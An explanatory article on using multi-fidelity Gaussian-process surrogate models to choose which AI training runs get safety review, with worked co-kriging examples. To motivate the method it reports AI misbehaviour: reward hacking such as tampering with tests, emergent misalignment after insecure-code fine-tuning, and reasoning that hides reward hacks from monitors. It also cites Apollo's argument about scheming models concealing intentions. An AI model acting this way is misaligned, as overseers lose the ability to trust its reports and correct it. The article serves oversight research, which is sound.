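# Multi-fidelity surrogate models for deciding which training runs need safety review

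## Which training runs get a safety review today, and why not all of them?

A multi-fidelity surrogate model is a statistical model that predicts the result of a slow, thorough test from many quick measurements and a few thorough ones, with an uncertainty estimate for each prediction. Engineers have used such models for decades. A team designing a wing, for example, can run a crude airflow simulation a thousand times but an accurate one only about twenty times. The surrogate model estimates how the crude results relate to the accurate ones, then predicts the accurate result for designs that only had the crude simulation. AI developers have a similar problem, because they train models much more often than they can examine them thoroughly for safety. They also have quick tests that give some indication of what a thorough examination would find. It is not yet clear whether these tests are good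 enough for the method to work on safety, and most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026.

### Training runs and full reviews

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pretraining, a neural network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across trillions of words, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) to improve the predictions. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to reproduce examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. At intervals the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint or snapshot, which testers can examine much as they would a finished model.

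A training run is one execution of training with a fixed starting model, dataset, method and settings. Developers rarely do full-scale pretraining runs, but they often repeat fine-tuning and reinforcement learning runs with a new dataset, a corrected scoring program or a different mix of tasks. Most of the resulting models never reach a customer.

A full review means completing the run at its intended scale and putting the resulting model through the full set of safety evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 illustrates how large this set has become. Anthropic measured what the model could contribute to chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and automated AI research, and how it responds to harmful requests and to users in a mental health crisis. It ran a one-week live bug bounty on prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the model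 reads. It also ran an automated audit for broader misbehaviour, in which two investigator models each pursued about 1,300 scenario descriptions, typically through many conversations per scenario. Staff collected complaints from pilot use, reviewed behaviour recorded during training and analysed the model's internal activations. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early checkpoint for signs that it would sabotage safety research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers similar ground, with chapters on weapons, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

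A safety review takes computing power, specialist labour and time, and its total cost is hard to estimate. The run must finish at full scale before the review can start, and the review then needs thousands of long conversations. Anthropic's published history of its safety policy (2026) says that the company once finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation" (elicitation is the work of getting a model to show everything it can do). Releases have not slowed to match, and Opus 4.8 came out about six weeks after Opus 4.7. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

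If, for example, a developer does 200 training runs but has the resources for only ten full safety reviews, it passes the other 190 runs on an estimate of their risk, even if nobody writes the estimate down. To estimate risk well, the developer needs proxies, which are measurements that stand in for a full review and take fewer resources. The developer can train a small model on the same data, stop a run early, add a vector to a model's activations to imitate the effect of training, or predict that effect by reading the data. Fidelity is how closely a measurement approximates the full review, so these are all low-fidelity measurements. The surrogate model uses the proxy measurements and any existing full reviews to predict each run's review result, and gives a variance for each prediction.

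### Ordinary runs with unwanted effects

Training runs with harmless subject matter can still have bad side effects, where a side effect is a change in behaviour that the developer did not intend and that falls outside the domain of the training data. Reviewing only the runs that look dangerous, such as those with data about pathogens or breaking into computers, would be simpler, but it would miss side effects from the other runs.

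Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model, in April 2026. Part of its training concerned business skills and robustness against adversarial agents, meaning other parties in a transaction that try to exploit the model. Anthropic found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and left it out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs, an outside testing firm, then tested Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which the model manages a retail business. Opus 4.8 did not repeat Opus 4.7's misconduct, but it was worse at running the business because it fell for scams more easily and negotiated poorer deals.

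Few reviewers would have picked out a negotiation dataset as a safety risk in advance. The dataset is said to have "contributed" to the model's dishonesty, but how much is hard to say. Anthropic says in its release announcement that Opus 4.8 is around four times less likely than its predecessor to let flaws in its own code pass unremarked, but other things changed between the two releases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deleting the dataset. The deletion may also have had a side effect. Opus 4.8 resists prompt injection less well than Opus 4.7, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, strongly suspects that the missing training against adversarial agents explains it. If he is right, removing data from a run needs testing as much as adding it does.

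A controlled experiment can isolate the cause, and the best known one is in *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025). The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as declaring that AI should enslave humans or offering harmful advice. The original model and a model fine-tuned on secure code gave no such answers. The broad misbehaviour also did not appear when the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the request so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a computer security class.

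This effect, in which training on data with a narrow flaw leads to broad misbehaviour, is called emergent misalignment. The security-class comparison suggests that datasets are hard to screen for it quickly. Two datasets contained the same faulty code, but only one was harmful, and the difference depended on what the code appeared to show about the character of the assistant that wrote it.

Reinforcement learning can also produce emergent misalignment when the scoring is flawed, even if the data contains no flawed examples. A model may learn to score well without doing the task as intended, for example by tampering with a test. Researchers call this a reward hack. Anthropic showed in 2025 that models that learned to hack rewards in its production training environments went on to misbehave in unrelated settings. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe that result in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment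 from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and report partially reproducing it outside Anthropic's systems.

A Google case from October 2026 involved a training setting that a summary of the data would leave out. Modern models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff read that reasoning to see what a model is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a post that accompanied the model's release, describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. The run was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reproduces the figures from Google's safety report. During training, vocabulary associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that go with reward hacking became 26 percent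 more frequent. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

If the 26 percent is the growth in hacking itself, the rate of silent hacks rose by a factor of 1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2, or about four. This estimate is rough because the 26 percent is an indirect indicator. Google also did a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused their decline in the first one.

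A record of only the tasks and data would have missed what mattered in this run, which was the text the scoring program could see. A surrogate model can only use recorded differences between runs, so the description of a run has to include its settings: the starting model, the scoring programs and what each one reads, the length of training, and the order of the stages. Mowshowitz notes a mistake similar to Google's in the training of Opus 4.8, where about 0.1 percent of episodes accidentally exposed the model's reasoning to supervision.

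The case also shows that a proxy can mislead. Counting suspicious words in a model's reasoning is easy and probably informative in many runs, but in this run the count fell while the hacking got worse. A reviewer who had only the word count would have recorded a large improvement.

### What triggers an evaluation now

The published rules for choosing what to evaluate all apply to models, mostly at release, rather than to individual training runs. They rely on computing power, elapsed time or measured capability.

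Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force until February 2026, a model needed a new round of dangerous-capability evaluations if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card*, a model qualified if it did better on automated tests in risky domains by a margin equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Opus 4.1 met neither condition relative to Opus 4. The policy stated that "no further testing is necessary" for such a model, but Anthropic voluntarily ran automated tests.

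Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, no longer uses the multiplier. Under this version, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering every publicly deployed model and any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. Between reports, Anthropic must produce a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also do so within 30 days of a finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together and justify each grouping.

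Developers often rely on their assessment of a stronger model when judging the risk of a weaker one. Anthropic placed Opus 4.8 between Opus 4.7 and the more powerful Claude Mythos Preview in capability, and concluded that it did not change the existing picture of risk from automated research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses the same reasoning, judging the model no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. Mowshowitz accepted this logic for Opus 4.8 but disliked its use as a reason to skip much of the manual testing, because he thought developers should stay in practice. He also worried that a developer could withhold a model as too dangerous and then cite it to show that the next one adds no danger, though he did not think that had happened here.

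The other frameworks are similar. Google organises its Frontier Safety Framework around "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds at which a model could do severe harm. In the first version, from May 2024, Google aimed to evaluate its models for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, applied to frontier models planned for release, and to incremental updates or distilled models when their capability rose by an unexpectedly large amount.

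The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The accompanying Code of Practice, published in July 2025, asks developers who sign it to run lighter evaluations at trigger points during a model's life, which they can define by time, training compute, stage of development or other measures. It also relaxes some duties, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the assessed model on relevant quick benchmarks, and the developer must know of no difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk. This provision comes closest to the multi-fidelity approach, because it lets developers use quick benchmarks to help decide whether a fuller evaluation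 is necessary. However, it includes no estimate of how often those benchmarks would be wrong.

### A compute trigger as a prediction

A rule that sends a model to review when its training compute passes some level is a prediction of risk from one variable. Write *x* for a run, *C(x)* for its compute and *y(x)* for the severity of the problems that a full review would find, and let the run fail if *y(x)* exceeds a tolerance *t*. The rule is: review *x* if *C(x)* ≥ *c*, otherwise pass it. This is sensible only if the probability

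P( *y(x)* > *t* | *C(x)* )

is acceptably small everywhere below *c*. A surrogate model estimates the same sort of probability, conditional on the data, the settings and the proxy results as well as the compute.

The single variable is useful because a developer knows it before the run begins, outsiders can check it more easily than most other properties of a run, and it predicts the abilities that come from pretraining fairly well. Anthropic observed in 2024 that capabilities were then improving "more smoothly with scale", but it still found the predictions hard to make. Its policy at the time required a sixfold safety buffer, so that a model could grow by that factor before it became dangerous, but the evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. Anthropic relied instead on empirical observation and "rough predictions", and added that quantitative predictions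 may become necessary.

Compute is close to useless for identifying which fine-tuning runs need review for side effects. For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens (word fragments) it processes. If we assume, for illustration, that each of the 6,000 examples in the insecure-code experiment contained 500 tokens and that pretraining used 10 trillion, the fine-tuning added 3 × 10⁶ / 10¹³ of the original compute, or 0.00003 percent. A fourfold trigger would require a review only after an extra 300 percent. Adjusting for better algorithms would not help, because the insecure code did not make the model more capable.

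An elapsed-time trigger eventually catches small changes, but it doesn't help decide which runs in the interval to review. Capability triggers work better for one class of risk. If a strong model cannot help an amateur make a pathogen, a model that is weaker across the board probably cannot either. Dispositions such as honesty don't follow capability in this way. From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, general capability rose modestly, honesty rose a good deal, and resistance to prompt injection fell. No single scale of capability predicts all of these changes. Anthropic evidently knows this, since it gave Opus 4.8 a complete alignment assessment even though the model had triggered no new risk report. But Anthropic did that assessment at the end, on a release candidate, and gave the many earlier runs no comparable examination.

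Developers do watch those runs to some extent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes sections on monitoring during training and on a review before internal deployment. In it, Anthropic also judges it "somewhat unlikely" that its training processes had produced severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment. It makes similar judgements on three other grounds, including its experience with earlier models and the results of the alignment assessment, and concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely". Four weak reasons can add up to a strong one, provided that they do not all fail together. If a model behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests, the alignment assessment would be misleading, and so would much of the evidence from earlier models that had passed similar tests. A surrogate model has to include how strongly its sources of evidence are correlated,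 and its output depends heavily on that correlation.

### Assessing the run as well as the final model

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, argues in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) that examining the last checkpoint will not be enough to detect scheming. It defines scheming as an AI covertly pursuing misaligned goals while concealing its intentions or capabilities from its developers. A scheming model escapes detection in the final checkpoint only if it avoids flagrant misconduct whenever its developers have effective oversight, and its reasoning is too obscure for anyone to work out how it would have acted in other circumstances. Training may bring about both conditions gradually, so an intermediate checkpoint might openly show a tendency that later training hides.

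Apollo thinks scheming is probably easier to catch in mid-training, but says it is very uncertain. It also concedes that nobody has yet seen such a schemer emerge in the wild, so nobody can be sure how to test for one. Apollo has an interest in the matter, since it intends to carry out these assessments itself. But the argument does not depend on scheming alone. The Google run is a small example of the same pattern with a more ordinary cause. The outputs of early checkpoints mentioned most of the shortcuts they took, while later checkpoints took more shortcuts and their outputs mentioned fewer.

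Apollo distinguishes three levels of access for outside assessors.

- Checkpoint evaluations need only the intermediate models. The assessor can send a fixed set of tests for the developer to run, or, better, question the checkpoints directly and follow up on what turns up.
- Data inspections open up the fine-tuning datasets, the reinforcement learning environments and the model's recorded attempts at tasks. They can establish whether bad behaviour occurred in training itself, where the scoring may have rewarded it.
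- Process reviews cover the developer's own decisions: what staff noticed during the run, and whether they responded by going back to an earlier checkpoint, repairing a scoring program or adding data.

The obstacle is protecting trade secrets, which is harder for some kinds than for others. Training data is valuable only in bulk, so assessors can work on the developer's machines with strict limits on what leaves them. An algorithmic trick can be described in two sentences, so an assessor can remember it and network controls can't protect it. For such tricks, Apollo falls back on confidentiality agreements and suggests starting with old runs or narrow slices of new ones. Apollo also proposes that the developer find two neighbouring checkpoints whose behaviour differs markedly and share only the data used in training between them. This would suit a surrogate model very well, because each pair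 links a known change in training to a known change in behaviour, which is the kind of record a statistical model of side effects needs.

Apollo is fairly optimistic about the time and labour that assessing a training run would take. Ordinary pre-release evaluations need the final or nearly final checkpoint, so every week they take can delay the release by a week. An assessment of the run can proceed in parallel with training and need not delay anything. This argument is more persuasive about delay than about labour, because somebody still has to read the data and interpret the checkpoints. Apollo also has in mind the pipeline behind a major release, where that effort is easy to justify. A developer with hundreds of lesser runs would still have to ration it, and would need a rule for choosing runs by their estimated risk.

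Apollo's reason for wanting process reviews applies equally to such a rule. When staff see a bad sign during training and adjust the run until the sign goes away, each correction may be reasonable, but enough of them amount to training against the sign. A developer that altered its runs until the surrogate model passed them would likewise be training against every proxy the model relies on. The relation between proxy and full review that the model had learned from earlier runs would then no longer hold for the new ones.

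## How does a Gaussian process combine cheap and expensive measurements?

The usual method for predicting full reviews from proxies comes from the study of computer simulations. In *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000) combined expensive runs of a detailed simulator with cheap runs of simpler versions, using two versions of an oil reservoir simulator as their example. The method joins two Gaussian processes, one for the cheap measurement and one for the part of the expensive result that the cheap measurement doesn't explain. Its track record is in engineering and chemistry, where the data are rather different from safety evaluation data.

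### A single Gaussian process

The developer first has to describe each run as a set of numbers, *x*. For a fine-tuning run, *x* might include the share of flawed training examples, the logarithm of the number of tokens, the size of the starting model, and a 1 or 0 for whether the scoring program reads the model's reasoning. Let *y*(*x*) be the result of a full review, such as the percentage of test questions to which the model gives a misaligned answer.

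A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which any finite set of values is jointly normal. A mean function and a kernel define it. The mean function μ(x) gives the expected result for a run before any data come in, and is often just a constant. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the results of two runs, and it expresses the assumption that similar runs have similar results. Rex, Qian and Peterson (2026), in *Multifidelity-Augmented Gaussian Process Inputs for Surrogate Modeling from Scarce Data*, use a common kernel:

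k(x, x′) = b² · exp( −½ · Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / λᵢ² )

Here *b* is the standard deviation of the results across runs, and λᵢ is the length scale of input *i*. Two runs that differ in a single input have a correlation of 0.61 if they are one length scale apart, 0.14 at two length scales, and 0.01 at three. The shorter an input's length scale, the more that input affects the result, and an input with a very long length scale has almost no effect. The developer can therefore learn which inputs matter by estimating the length scales from data.

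The kernel gives two runs a correlation of 1 if their descriptions are identical. Google's run with the misplaced penalty and its comparison run would have identical descriptions if there were no entry for what the scoring program could read.

Suppose the developer has reviewed *n* runs, with descriptions X and results y, and that each result carries independent noise of variance σ². The standard rules for normal distributions then give the prediction for a new run:

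mean(x) = μ(x) + k(x, X) · [K + σ²I]⁻¹ · (y − μ(X))

variance(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) · [K + σ²I]⁻¹ · k(X, x)

K is the *n* × *n* matrix of covariances among the reviewed runs, k(x, X) is the row of covariances between the new run and each of them, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is the prior guess plus a weighted sum of the differences between what the reviews found and what the developer expected. Reviews of runs similar to the new one get more weight. The inverse matrix corrects for duplication, so two reviews of nearly identical runs count for little more than one.

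With a single noise-free review, of a run x′ whose correlation with *x* is *r*, the formulas shrink to

mean(x) = μ(x) + r · (y(x′) − μ(x′)) and variance(x) = b² · (1 − r²).

The variance does not depend on *y*, so a surprising review result reduces the uncertainty about neighbouring runs by as much as an expected one. This helps with planning, because the developer can calculate beforehand how much a given review would narrow its predictions. It is also a weakness, because a surprising result is a reason to doubt the whole model, and the formulas reflect that doubt only if the developer re-estimates *b* and the length scales.

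If ten reviews are spread over 200 runs, most runs are not close to any reviewed run. Their predictions stay near μ, with a standard deviation near *b*, so the developer learns almost nothing about them beyond what it assumed at the start.

### Adding a proxy

Kennedy and O'Hagan's model for two fidelities is

y_H(x) = ρ · y_L(x) + δ(x)

where y_L(x) is the proxy result for run *x*, y_H(x) is the full-review result, and ρ is a constant. The discrepancy δ(x) is a second Gaussian process, independent of the first, with a mean and kernel of its own. If y_L has standard deviation σ_L and δ has standard deviation σ_δ, the correlation between the proxy and the full result for the same run is

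ρσ_L / √(ρ²σ_L² + σ_δ²).

The constant ρ is a scale factor, which is different from this correlation. If the developer recorded the proxy as a fraction instead of a percentage, ρ would become a hundred times larger, but the correlation would stay the same.

Because y_L and δ are independent, the covariance between any two measurements follows directly from the formula. With k_L as the proxy's kernel and k_δ as the discrepancy's, the joint covariance matrix has four blocks:

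| | Proxy results | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy results** | k_L | ρ·k_L |
| **Full reviews** | ρ·k_L | ρ²·k_L + k_δ |

The developer puts all its proxy and review results into one list and applies the same mean and variance formulas with this larger matrix. The blocks with ρ·k_L let a proxy result on one run shift the predicted review result for another. This procedure is called co-kriging, after "kriging", the name for Gaussian process prediction in geostatistics, where the method began.

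The model rests on an assumption that Le Gratiet (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of hierarchical multi-fidelity codes*, states as

Cov( y_H(x), y_L(x′) | y_L(x) ) = 0 for every x′ other than *x*.

The formula assumes that once a developer knows the proxy result for run *x*, proxy results on other runs add no information about the full review of *x*. Those other results still help predict runs that have had no proxy test. The assumption is reasonable when the two fidelities respond to the same causes at the same points, but some training runs could violate it. Suppose a full-size model starts to misbehave when 10 percent of its data is flawed, and a small model only at 20 percent. For a run with 12 percent flawed data, a small model trained on the same mixture does not misbehave. A small model trained on a mixture with 24 percent flawed data would be a much better guide, but the formula gives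 its result no weight.

Kennedy and O'Hagan's version inverts the whole matrix at once. Le Gratiet (2012), in *Recursive co-kriging model for Design of Computer experiments*, reached the same predictions in stages. The developer fits an ordinary Gaussian process to the proxy results, which gives a mean μ_L(x) and a variance s_L²(x) for every run. For each reviewed run it then subtracts ρ times the proxy result from the review result, and fits another ordinary Gaussian process to these differences, with mean μ_δ(x) and variance s_δ²(x). The prediction adds the two:

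mean_H(x) = ρ · μ_L(x) + μ_δ(x)

variance_H(x) = ρ² · s_L²(x) + s_δ²(x)

Le Gratiet proved that this mean and variance match those of the original model if every run with an expensive result also has a cheap one. Developers can easily meet that condition by running the proxy first.

The recursive form takes less computation because the work of inverting a matrix grows with the cube of its size, so inverting several small matrices takes less work than inverting one large one. With five kinds of measurement and 200 results of each, a single matrix has 1,000 rows, and inverting it takes about 25 times as much work as inverting five matrices of 200 rows. With 200 proxy results and ten reviews, however, the saving is only about 14 percent, and either calculation is trivial compared with the computation in a training run. The practical benefits for a developer are that smaller matrices are less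 prone to numerical trouble and that the two terms of the variance show whether the uncertainty about a run comes from a missing proxy result or from the proxy's own limits. More proxy tests can reduce only the uncertainty from missing proxy results.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a proxy and a full review both measure the percentage of misaligned answers. Across runs, the proxy has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, ρ is 1.5, and δ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. The scaled proxy then has a standard deviation of 1.5 × 4 = 6, and the full result has a standard deviation of √(6² + 3²) ≈ 6.7. The correlation between the proxy and the full result is therefore 6 / 6.7 ≈ 0.89.

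Run A has a proxy reading of 4 and no review. Its predicted result is

1.5 × 4 + 1 = 7, with a standard deviation of 3.

The developer's limit is 12, which is (12 − 7) / 3 = 1.67 standard deviations above the prediction. A normal variable has a 4.8 percent chance of being at least that far above its mean.

Run B is similar to run A, and the discrepancies of the two runs have a correlation of 0.8. With the kernel above, this would mean that they differ by about two thirds of a length scale in one input. Run B has a proxy reading of 6, so the model predicts 1.5 × 6 + 1 = 10. The developer reviews run B fully and it scores 14. Its discrepancy was therefore

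14 − 1.5 × 6 = 5,

which is 4 points above the expected discrepancy of 1. Because the discrepancies are correlated, run A's expected discrepancy rises too, by 0.8 of the surprise:

1 + 0.8 × (5 − 1) = 4.2.

Its variance falls from 9 to 9 × (1 − 0.8²) = 3.24, which is a standard deviation of 1.8. The new prediction for run A is

1.5 × 4 + 4.2 = 10.2, with a standard deviation of 1.8.

The limit is now one standard deviation above the prediction, so the chance of exceeding it is 16 percent. Run A's estimated risk has more than tripled without any new test of the run. The risk rose even though the developer is now more certain about run A, because the gap between the prediction and the limit shrank by a larger proportion than the standard deviation did. Whether 16 percent justifies a full review depends on how expensive the review is and how harmful it would be to miss a bad run.

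The calculation treats the proxy reading of 4 as exact. If run A had no proxy test and its proxy value were estimated from similar runs with a standard deviation of 2, that uncertainty would carry over into the prediction. *On Some Tunable Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization Frameworks* (2025) explains that the proxy's variance is multiplied by ρ² when it is added to the prediction's variance. Before the review of run B, the prediction would have had a variance of 1.5² × 2² + 3² = 18 and a standard deviation of 4.2 instead of 3.

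The figure of 0.8 for the similarity of the two runs came from nowhere, and in practice the developer would have to estimate it. The answer depends on it in a way that is hard to guess:

| Correlation of the discrepancies | Prediction for run A | Chance of exceeding 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 ± 3.0 | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 9.0 ± 2.6 | 12% |
| 0.8 | 10.2 ± 1.8 | 16% |
| 0.95 | 10.8 ± 0.9 | 10% |

A higher correlation moves the prediction for run A closer to the limit, but it also reduces the uncertainty around that prediction. In this example, the estimated chance that run A exceeds the limit happens to peak at a correlation of 0.8, so overestimating or underestimating the correlation would make the run look safer.

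### What safety data change

The original model suits simulators that produce continuous quantities and give the same output every time, but safety reviews usually count things, such as misaligned answers or successful attacks. Because the model's predictions follow a normal distribution, they can give some probability to percentages below zero, which are impossible. In the example, a run with a proxy reading of 0 has a prediction of 1 ± 3, which implies a 37 percent chance of a negative rate of misbehaviour.

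Statisticians normally handle this by placing the Gaussian process on the log-odds of misbehaviour, log(p / (1 − p)), and treating the observed count as a binomial draw with probability *p*. The relation y_H = ρ·y_L + δ then holds between log-odds. On that scale a rise from 1 to 2 percent is about as large as a rise from 20 to 34 percent, which suits rare behaviours better than percentage points do. The binomial model also accounts for the number of questions. If a model gives no bad answers to 50 questions, its true rate could still be nearly 6 percent, whereas no bad answers to 5,000 would put the rate below 0.1 percent. However, the exact formulas no longer apply, so the software has to approximate the prediction.

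A similar method works for reviews that end in a yes or a no, with the Gaussian process setting the probability of failure. But if the reviews produce scores, a developer should keep them and apply the limit at the end, because a verdict alone discards information. Scores of 0.1 and 11.9 would both pass a limit of 12, and the developer would want to know which a neighbouring run had received.

**Noise between random seeds.** Two training runs with the same settings can end differently, because the order of the data and other details depend on random numbers. Le Gratiet's 2011 model cannot account for this variation because it assumes that the developer observes each output without measurement error. This is easy to fix by adding a noise variance to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, with a separate value for each fidelity. Current software offers this option, though SMT's *Multi-Fidelity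 Co-Kriging (MFCK)*, the manual page for one implementation, shows that it is off by default.

Suppose seeds add noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 to each full review in the worked example. Part of run B's bad score may then have been bad luck, so less of it carries over to run A. The weight on the surprise falls from 0.8 to 7.2 / (9 + 2.25) = 0.64, where 7.2 is the covariance of the two discrepancies. Run A's prediction becomes 9.6 ± 2.1, and the chance that its average over seeds exceeds 12 is about 12 percent. But the developer releases one model, not an average over seeds, so the prediction should also include run A's own seed noise. This raises the standard deviation to 2.6 and the chance that the released model's score exceeds 12 to 17 percent. A report of such a probability ought to specify whether it is for the average over seeds or for the released model.

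Noise in the proxy also undermines the assumption about other runs. If a developer has only a noisy reading of y_L(x), the proxy results of neighbouring runs can help estimate its true value. The full covariance matrix accounts for this once it includes the noise.

Kennedy and O'Hagan's model extends to several simulators ranked by accuracy, where each level depends on the one just below. Proxies such as a small model, a shortened run, a steering vector and a forecast from the data can't be ranked this way, because each leaves out something different and nobody can say in advance which is closest to a full review.

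One alternative is to treat the type of test as another input. Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources*, describe a kernel of this kind,

k( (x, ℓ), (x′, ℓ′) ) = k_input(x, x′) × k_source(ℓ, ℓ′),

in which ℓ labels the source. The second factor amounts to a table of how closely each pair of tests agrees, and no ranking is necessary. The simplification is that every test shares the same notion of similar runs. Giving each pair of sources its own kernel would remove that restriction, but Rex and colleagues point out that the number of parameters then grows with the square of the number of sources and the calculations often become unstable.

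To use Rex and colleagues' own method, one needs to know only which measurement is the most faithful. The method fits a surrogate model to one lower-fidelity source, then uses that model's predictions as an extra input to the surrogate for the next source, and so on. The final Gaussian process takes as inputs the run's description and the predictions for every lower-fidelity source. In their tests on chemical kinetics and aerospace propulsion, the method was more accurate and took less computing than existing methods. However, each proxy adds a length scale to estimate, and in the last stage that estimate can come only from the full reviews.

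Suppose two proxies each predict the full result with an error of 3 points. If their errors are independent, the average of the predictions has an error of 2.1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, as they might when both proxies rely on the same small model, the average has an error of 2.8, so adding the second proxy barely improves the prediction.

A constant ρ implies that each extra point on the proxy adds the same amount to the expected review result. *Week 6*, a lecture on multifidelity modelling, gives an example where this fails. The low-fidelity function is sin(8πx), and the high-fidelity function is (x − √2) sin²(8πx). Squaring makes low-fidelity values of +1 and −1 equivalent, so no straight line fits the data well, even though the low-fidelity value and *x* together determine the high-fidelity value exactly. The linear model fits badly even with 50 low-fidelity points and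 a high-fidelity result at every fourth one.

The same lecture then fits a model that Perdikaris and colleagues proposed in 2017, and this one follows the expensive function very closely. It replaces the product ρ·y_L(x) with an unknown function of the proxy result. In practice, the proxy result becomes an extra input to the Gaussian process for the expensive result, alongside the description *x*, as *A multifidelity approach coupling parameter space reduction and nonintrusive POD* explains for ship hull design. The proxy's effect can then be nonlinear, level off, or differ between kinds of run. Like the recursive form, the method needs a proxy result for every run that has an expensive one.

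A developer could easily need this flexibility for safety data. For example, a small model might show no misbehaviour until the flawed share of its data passes some threshold, while the full-size model gets steadily worse. But the lecture's data have no noise and only one input. Many different curves could fit ten noisy reviews across half a dozen inputs about equally well, so the developer might do better with a straight line on the log-odds scale until it has more reviews.

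### When a proxy makes prediction worse

A useless proxy can do harm in practice because the developer has to estimate ρ and spends resources on proxy tests that could have gone to full reviews. Both problems show up in experiments. In theory, a developer that knew the true parameters would avoid any harm by setting ρ to zero and ignoring the proxy.

Toal's *Some Considerations Regarding the Use of Multi-fidelity Kriging* compares co-kriging with an ordinary Gaussian process that spends the same total budget on expensive points alone. Toal used four mathematical test functions and built cheap versions of each, varying how closely they agreed with the original. Toal measured agreement by r², the square of the correlation between the cheap and expensive values. Co-kriging never did better than the ordinary Gaussian process when r² was below 0.5. With a few exceptions, only one of the four functions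 showed a consistent benefit below 0.9.

Toal recommends using co-kriging only if r² is above 0.9, spending between 10 and 80 percent of the budget on cheap measurements, and having somewhat more cheap points than expensive ones. The proxy in the worked example has an r² of 0.80, so it would not meet the first condition.

The budget condition constrains a developer with 200 runs and the resources for ten full reviews. If a proxy takes a hundredth of the resources of a review, applying it to every run uses a fifth of the budget and leaves eight reviews. If it takes a twentieth, applying it to every run uses the whole budget and leaves no reviews with which to estimate ρ.

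Toal also found why bad proxies make predictions worse. For three of the four functions, the fitted ρ did not approach zero when the cheap and expensive versions were unrelated, so the model kept using cheap data that it should have ignored. For two functions, adding more data from a poorly correlated source made the predictions even worse. Extra expensive points improved every model, but an ordinary Gaussian process with the same budget still did better when the correlation was low.

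Toal's engineering cases show that the effect can be large in either direction. In one, an accurate simulation of a jet engine casing took about six days, and a cruder one took a thirtieth of the time and agreed with it closely (r² = 0.97). Toal built each model three times from different sets of points. With five accurate simulations alone, the predictions had r² values of 0.82, 0.76 and 0.03 against the true results. Replacing one of the five with 30 crude simulations raised these to 0.98, 0.93 and 0.85. This is encouraging for anyone who can make very few accurate measurements, though an r² of 0.97 would be hard to achieve with a safety proxy.

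Another case concerned the drag of an aircraft wing section, averaged over three speeds. With 150 full results, an ordinary Gaussian process predicted the average with an r² of 0.94. Toal replaced 50 of them with results at one high speed, which tracked the average well, and the r² rose to 0.96. When the single-speed results instead came from a low speed whose drag had almost no relation to the average, they lowered the r² to 0.22, even though the model still had 100 full results.

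The threshold of 0.9 is probably somewhat strict. Toal reports a compressor design in which the cheap simulation's r² was between 0.85 and 0.94, depending on the quantity, and co-kriging still gave much better predictions than the expensive simulations alone. In *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research*, Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues (2024) suggest that the cheap source should have an r² above 0.8 and cost less than about a tenth as much as the expensive measurement. They studied a different task, the search for the best molecule or material, and measured how much of the budget the cheap source saved. In three chemistry problems with good cheap sources, the best savings were between 56 and 68 percent. When they degraded the source in one of these problems to an r² of 0.49 and half the cost of a real experiment, one search method saved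 7 percent and the other was scored as not reaching the target.

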